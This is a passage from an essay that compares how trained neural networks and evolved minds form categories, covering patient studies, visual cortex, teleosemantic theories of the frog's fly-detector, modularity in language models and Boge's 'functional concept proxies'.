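In the simulations, damaging the visual units mainly harmed performance on living things, and damaging the functional units harmed performance only on non-living things, even though no part of the network was reserved for either category. After visual damage, the network also had trouble retrieving functional facts about living things, because the few functional units involved had depended on support from the many visual ones. This result answered an obvious objection to the account, which was that patients who have trouble recognising animals often forget what animals do as well as how they look.

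Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, disputed the network's explanation. They argued that "what it does or is for" is too narrow, because it leaves out facts such as where an animal lives. When they asked people to mark all the non-sensory information in definitions, the difference between living and non-living things, on which the network's explanation depends, nearly disappeared. They also reported a patient, E.W., who had lost knowledge of animals but not of fruit and vegetables, and who knew no less about how animals look than about their other properties. Their *domain-specific* account proposes that evolution produced separate brain systems for animals and plant foods because recognising both quickly mattered for survival.

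Its most striking support comes from Farah herself. Farah and Rabinowitz (2003) tested Adam, a 16-year-old who had suffered brain damage when he was one day old. He did badly on both visual and non-visual questions about living things, but close to normally on questions about other things. If the brain divided knowledge only by type of information, or could assign any tissue to any subject, he should have been able to learn about animals some other way in those 16 years.

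Researchers have not settled on either account. J.B.R.'s trouble with gemstones and musical instruments is hard to explain by damage to a system that evolved for animals, unless the infection also damaged neighbouring systems. Some apparent losses of knowledge about living things have also shrunk or disappeared when researchers matched the pictures for familiarity and visual complexity, though others have remained.

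Neither account in this dispute requires the brain to group things by function. On the sensory-functional account, facts about use have their own store, but hammers and saws need not be close together in it. On the domain-specific account, the brain has systems that evolved to recognise things that mattered to our ancestors, and within each system things could be arranged by appearance. Knowing what an object is for also seems to be separate from being able to use it. Mahon and Caramazza (2009) review patients who can no longer make the movements needed to use an object such as a hammer, but can still name it and explain what it is for.

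### Is visual cortex organised around behaviour?

Parts of the visual cortex respond most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or tools, and most researchers describe these areas by category. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, propose that the areas are organised around natural behaviours instead, such as navigating, interacting with others or handling objects.

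Ritchie and colleagues give the example of a jogger who meets a woman walking a dog. To run past, the jogger needs to know how wet the grass is, how far away the trees are, how fast the woman is walking and whether the dog might lunge. All of this helps the jogger navigate, but researchers count only some of it as part of a scene, and they usually leave people and animals out of scene studies on purpose. If the jogger stops to pet the dog instead, the dog's temperament matters much more than the wetness of the grass. Ritchie and colleagues also deny that categorising is a natural behaviour, because people seldom need to label a dog outside laboratories and classrooms, and they can see that grass is slippery without first working out what it is.

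Some researchers argue that the usual experiments exaggerate the borders between categories. In brain scans of three people, an area that responds to faces gave a much stronger average response to nine face-related concepts than to nine objects. But when the researchers ranked all 720 concepts in the data by the strength of the response, the responses declined smoothly, with no gap between faces and everything else. An experiment that samples only the extremes will find two separate groups even if the full set has no gap.

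The smooth ranking is good evidence against sharp categories but little evidence for what should replace them, because responses could decline just as smoothly with how much a thing *looks* like a face. The proposal's distinctive prediction is that an area should respond to very different things if they serve the same behaviour. The match between scene areas and ways of moving through a place fits this prediction reasonably well, but the lookalike experiment fits it badly. The visual cortex grouped cow mugs with animals whichever question people were answering, even though people behave differently towards mugs and cows. Goals may influence other areas more, or have more influence during real activity than in a scanner, but Ritchie and colleagues' proposal is still more a research programme than a result.

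### What a network should be compared with

People and animals therefore provide no single standard for grouping by function. The same adult can sort by theme when left alone, by purpose in an emergency such as a house fire, and by shape when learning a new word, while part of the visual cortex responds to a cow-shaped mug much as it does to a cow. Age also matters, as the infants who treated foods like tools and the young vervets show. A claim that a network groups things "less functionally than people do" needs to specify which people, what task they were doing, and whether the comparison is with their choices or with activity in a particular part of their brains.

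## Where the comparison with evolved minds breaks down

Evolution and training both keep what works, so it is tempting to argue from one to the other:

1. Evolution and training both select for solving problems.
2. The problems a system has to solve shape which things it treats as alike.
3. Evolved minds and trained networks therefore both end up with categories based on function.

The conclusion is too strong even for animals, since pigeons can sort photographs largely by appearance. It might still be true that networks group things by function about as much as animals do, and for the same reasons. But that would require evolution and training to pose similar problems, and networks to form their categories without human help.

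### A frog, a fly and a dark speck

Frogs shoot out their tongues at small, dark things that move past their eyes, which usually gets them a meal. Each time, some state of the frog's visual system becomes active. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this state represents a fly, food or only a dark speck. The three answers differ about when the frog is making a mistake:

| What the frog snaps at | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
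|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Right | Right | Right |
| A small edible beetle | Mistaken | Right | Right |
| A rolling lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Right |
| An experimenter's hand | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The frog example raises the same question as the cow mug, because "fly" is a kind, "food" is a category based on use, and "small, dark, moving thing" describes an appearance.

Many of the proposed answers start from selected function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Wright's formula from the 1970s: the function of X is Z if Z results from X being there, and X is there because it does Z. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, although it no longer has that causal role.

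Selected function is useful for explaining representation because a state can fail to do what it was selected to do. If a state represented whatever caused it, someone who mistook crumpled paper for a cat would be in a state that represents "cat or crumpled paper", and so would not be mistaken. Theories based on selected function avoid this problem because they define what a state represents by what it is supposed to do.

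Millikan works out what a frog's internal state represents by looking at the system that uses it. That system, which catches prey, helped earlier frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, so for Millikan the state represents frog food. *Teleosemantics* (2016) treats vervet alarm calls in the same way. A call's meaning depends on the monkeys that respond to it and on the circumstances in which their response helps them survive, regardless of how the caller recognised the predator.

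Neander holds that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because those are the features its visual system responds to. A frog can't see whether something is nutritious, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. It could favour a response to small, dark, moving things because they were often nutritious. On her view, this link with food explains why the response evolved, but it isn't part of what the state represents.

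Shea also requires that the system use a state for the information it carries. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains, a state that merely correlates with something does not yet represent it. History also matters. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that an exact copy of a person, formed by chance, would not immediately have settled representations, though its parts would have the same causal roles as the original's. The information condition alone does not settle the frog's case, because the frog's state carries information about both specks and food, and its feeding depends on both.

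Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle the matter either. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide in the frog's pond, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive. In the frog's case, however, both properties were causes, because detecting small, dark, moving things helped frogs only when those things were food. A theory needs a further rule to choose between these causes, and Millikan and Neander choose different ones.

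*How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes an empirical test instead of relying on intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one argument against saying that the frog represents food is that this fits badly with mainstream theories of vision, in which a system represents visible features before invisible ones. But *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem, including Shea's, and reports that none seems to have convinced the field.

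The dispute is a problem for anyone who argues that evolution leads minds to group things by function. Millikan and Neander both accept that selection shaped the frog's visual system because frogs need food, but on Neander's account, that system still groups things by appearance.

### Does training give features a function?

If functions can come only from natural selection, nothing in a network has one. Neander's definition for physiology refers to the fitness of an organism's ancestors and to its genotype, and a network has neither. Other philosophers accept more sources of function, including learning (Papineau) and conditioning (Dretske). Garson suggests that selection can occur when some structures last and others disappear, even if none of them copies itself.

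*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training plays the same role for language models as evolution does for organisms, because the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helps to minimise the loss. In the invented network that stored colour alongside the answer, the unit for the answer survived weight decay because it kept the error low, so it is there because of what it does, as Wright's formula requires. Without weight decay, the unit for colour could have been left over from the random starting weights and had no function. A feature can therefore be present in a trained network without training having kept it because of anything it does.

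*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises a more specific doubt. On Millikan's account, performing a function involves representation only if it depends on some mapping between internal states and the outside world. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text, a task that concerns the probabilities of words. A feature that responds to "coconut" lowers the loss if it helps to predict the next word, whether or not coconuts exist. On this view, the feature may have a function, but one that concerns text.

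The doubt is weaker for models that receive further training. If a model gets a reward whenever a program it writes runs correctly, a feature may survive because it tracks what the program does, not only which words tend to follow one another.

The frog's problem is sharper for an image classifier. Suppose training keeps a feature that responds to certain curved shapes and makes the answer "mug" more likely. Neander's approach suggests that the feature represents the shapes. On Millikan's approach, what it represents depends on what had to be true for the feature to reduce the error. Someone had to have labelled the photograph "mug", but the object didn't have to be something anyone could drink from. If the labellers had also called solid plaster mugs "mugs", the feature would have been just as successful. A frog that eats only pellets will starve, but nothing comparable happens to a network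 that groups plaster mugs with real ones. Like the argument from the loss, selected function therefore supports grouping by use only if the labels follow use.

One could reply that evolution doesn't solve an animal's own problems either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Pietroski's story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation allows some of them to detect red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red of the sunrise. The mutation spreads because the climb happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. But the kimu are after red, and would walk straight towards a red flag planted among the predators.

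An animal's goals can differ from the problem that natural selection solved, but the two are still connected, because an animal whose goals regularly get it killed leaves few descendants. A classifier's error is connected to the use of a mug only through the people who chose the labels.

### Categories that people have already made

People often label things by their use, and much of what they write also groups things that way. This helps a network learn functional categories, but it weakens the comparison with evolution. When two systems reach the same categories independently, their agreement is evidence that the categories suit the problem, but it is much weaker evidence when one system learned the categories from the other.

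Colour words are a clear case of language models inheriting a human grouping by appearance. *The Vector Grounding Problem* reviews a study in which models arranged colour words much as a standard colour space arranges colours, with distances that reflect how different they look to people. Models that learn only from text have never had to tell ripe fruit from unripe. They can pick up the arrangement because people who see colour wrote the text, in which words for similar colours may occur together more often.

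Richer data would not remove the difficulty. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a hypothetical implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network that learned to predict millions of these recordings would have far more information about mugs than a language model. But the recordings would still come from people, who lift mugs by the handle and drink from them, so the network could learn the human use of mugs without labels.

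But inheritance can't explain every agreement. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the position of a pendulum from its earlier positions. The network had to compress the data into three units. After training, one unit was barely active. The other two tracked the damping constant, which determines how quickly the swing dies down, and the spring constant, which determines how strongly the pendulum returns to the middle, although nobody had given the network either concept.

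This is better evidence of convergence than a classifier's agreement with its labels. But the positions came from a simulation whose equation contains exactly those two constants, so any sufficiently compact description of the data would have to include equivalent information. Although the researchers supplied no categories, they chose a simulated system in which two quantities explained how the swings differed.

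### Is modularity convergent?

Han and colleagues found that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on largely different neurons in language models. They suggest that this kind of organisation may be a general principle of intelligent systems, and compare it to echolocation, which bats and whales evolved separately. But language models don't develop independently of human brains, because they learn from text by people whose brains already have this organisation. The training data may already reflect the division, since mathematics textbooks contain mostly formal reasoning and novels contain a lot of social reasoning.

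Han and colleagues give a reasonable answer. Text doesn't specify which neurons should do what, and predicting it often requires several kinds of reasoning at once. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to narrow down the suspects, work out their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons did all of this, the computations could interfere with one another, and a change during training that improved social reasoning might make arithmetic worse. Separate neurons reduce both problems in brains as much as in networks.

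This explanation doesn't depend on human text, and neither does some of the evidence for specialisation. The recurrent networks that learned 20 laboratory tasks weren't trained on text, yet in some of them the units formed groups for particular tasks. But interference only explains why a system might divide its work, not why it would divide it the same way people do. All six of Han and colleagues' models were trained on large collections of text and then trained further to follow instructions, so comparing them with one another can't rule out that they inherited these divisions from human text.

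Different training data could test this:

- **Data without human authors.** Researchers could train networks on simulated worlds in which objects collide, agents pursue goals and numerical patterns repeat. If the networks still separated physical, social and formal reasoning, they could not have taken the division from human writing, though the designers of the simulation might have built it in.
- **The same reasoning in different mixtures.** One collection of texts could keep each kind of reasoning in its own documents, and another could combine all of them in every document. If models take the division from the way text is organised, it should be weaker after training on the mixed collection. If interference causes it, it should remain or become stronger.
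- **Domains that cut across human ones.** In an invented world, predicting objects and predicting agents could require the same calculation. Networks that separated them anyway would be following subject matter instead of computation.

### What energy costs can explain

The activity of neurons accounts for roughly a fifth of the human body's energy use, and a brain saves energy if only a few neurons are active at a time. It can do this by giving each kind of task its own neurons, so the need to save energy might be why brains are modular.

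The language models are evidence against that explanation. They became modular even though, as Han and colleagues point out, their loss function doesn't penalise the number of active neurons, so pressure to save energy doesn't seem to be necessary for modularity. The evidence would be weaker if the models inherited the division from human text, because pressure to save energy could still have produced it in the writers' brains. The recurrent networks avoid this problem because they did not learn from text, but they show specialisation for single tasks, not for the four human domains.

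Energy costs could affect which inputs a brain treats as alike, even if they don't explain which neurons do what. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, a penalty on hidden activations and output weights made the network represent inputs with the same answer identically. A brain that saves energy by limiting its activity may be under similar pressure. If so, energy costs would make evolved minds group inputs by task category more strongly than networks without such a penalty do.

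### Bodies and hunger

Which information is worth representing depends on what a system can do. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rat in a maze in *Use and usability*. The texture of the walls does not help the rat find its way through, but it matters if the rat might climb out. A body can also make information unnecessary. A robot whose legs can handle any terrain has less need to represent its texture, and a robot that never moves may not need to represent its own location.

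Bodies affect which functions matter. A squirrel might group trees by whether it can climb them, while a deer in the same forest might group them by whether they provide cover. A system without a body of its own may still group things by function. If a network controls a climbing robot, surfaces that the robot can climb call for similar commands, whatever they look like. Researchers could measure the body's effect by training identical networks to control two different simulated bodies in the same world and comparing how they group the same pictures.

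Which properties of an object matter depends on current needs. An apple belongs with bread for a hungry person, but with a stone for someone who needs a weight to stop papers from blowing away, even though it looks the same to both. An animal therefore needs to keep some information that makes no difference to its current purpose. If a rat kept no information about the walls because it only needed to find its way, it would lack that information when it needed to climb. Baker and colleagues add that finding the way may be part of finding food, which may be part of staying alive. The more broadly one describes the rat's task, the more information is useful.

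A person can practise arithmetic and then learn the guitar, and concepts are useful because they can change as circumstances do. Boge argues that networks lack this flexibility because training minimises a single loss function and so has a single objective. The argument works well for image classifiers, because training on one fixed task does not reward a network for preserving differences that the task ignores, and neural collapse removes at least some of them.

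The contrast between a network's single objective and an animal's changing needs is less convincing for language models. Predicting text is one objective, but it includes many tasks, and the prompt determines which one applies. After one set of examples, the correct word to follow "hot" is its opposite, and after another it may be its French translation. The prompt changes what matters about the word, much as hunger changes what matters about an apple. A prompt usually comes from outside, though, while hunger arises in the animal and lasts until it eats. This difference may matter for whether a system has goals of its own, but it probably matters less for how features are organised, because both kinds of system have to keep several groupings available and use the one that currently applies.

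### Features that stand in for concepts

Even if a feature has behaved like a human category in every test so far, Boge would still hesitate to say that the network has the concept. By his modest standard, a concept is fairly stable, can change with experience and combines with other concepts. Some animals can meet this standard. The parrot Alex, for example, could answer questions about whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, including objects he had never seen.

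Boge proposes that networks have *functional concept proxies* instead. A proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in some set, but fails to do so in at least one task outside it. He illustrates the idea with a picture-generating network in which Bau and colleagues (2018) found units that corresponded to trees. As they switched off more of these units, the trees disappeared from the pictures. In this task, the units played the role that a concept of trees plays for a person drawing a landscape.

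Other units in the same kind of network produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, and switching them off improved the pictures. Boge concludes that a network that treats smudges as a normal part of a bedroom has learned correlations between pixels rather than what a bed is. He takes deliberately altered images as further evidence. In one example, a network correctly identified an image of a panda, but confidently labelled it a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice.

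Boge thinks that crediting the network with alien concepts stretches the word "concept" too far. If a little make-up stopped a police officer from recognising a fugitive, we wouldn't credit the officer with an alien concept of the fugitive. But some of the networks' mistakes are less strange than they appear. In experiments that Boge discusses, people could predict which wrong labels a network would give to altered images. Buckner argues that the usual tests are also biased, partly because the network has to choose from a limited list of labels.

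The idea of a proxy doesn't cleanly separate trained networks from evolved minds. In its pond, the frog's visual state guides it to food much as a concept of food would, but not among rolling pellets. Boge allows that some organisms, perhaps plants, may have proxies instead of concepts. So the useful question about a frog or a network is which tasks its state or feature can handle, and which changes make it fail.

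### Useful features without a human name

A feature could also be useful without matching any human concept. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on cues that don't work elsewhere. Boge calls the opposite case the Actually Smart Hans Problem, where a network relies on features that do work elsewhere but that people have no concept for.

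An experiment in particle physics suggests how this could happen. Baldi and colleagues (2014) trained a network to pick out simulated collisions involving a hypothetical heavy particle. They gave it basic measurements, such as a particle's momentum across the beam, or quantities that physicists calculate from them, such as the mass of a particle that has decayed, or both. Adding the calculated quantities to the basic measurements improved the results only a little, so the network could already extract most of that information from the measurements themselves. It did noticeably worse with only the calculated quantities, so the basic measurements must have contained useful information that those quantities left out, and the network had found some of it.

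Chang and colleagues (2018) reached a different result for another task. They reweighted simulated data so that a chosen quantity no longer helped to identify a new particle. In one simulation, removing information about the particle's mass reduced the network to guessing. In another, they also had to remove information about the angles at which electrons and positrons flew off. In both simulations, the network seems to have relied only on existing physical concepts. Researchers therefore have to test each task separately to find out whether a network uses something that people have no name for.

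A test that uses human categories as the standard, such as whether a network groups tools, foods or drinking vessels together, can detect only functions that people have already named. A feature that matches none of them may respond to appearance, or to something useful that nobody has described. Researchers could distinguish the two as they would for a named function, by combining crossed inputs with an intervention on the feature.
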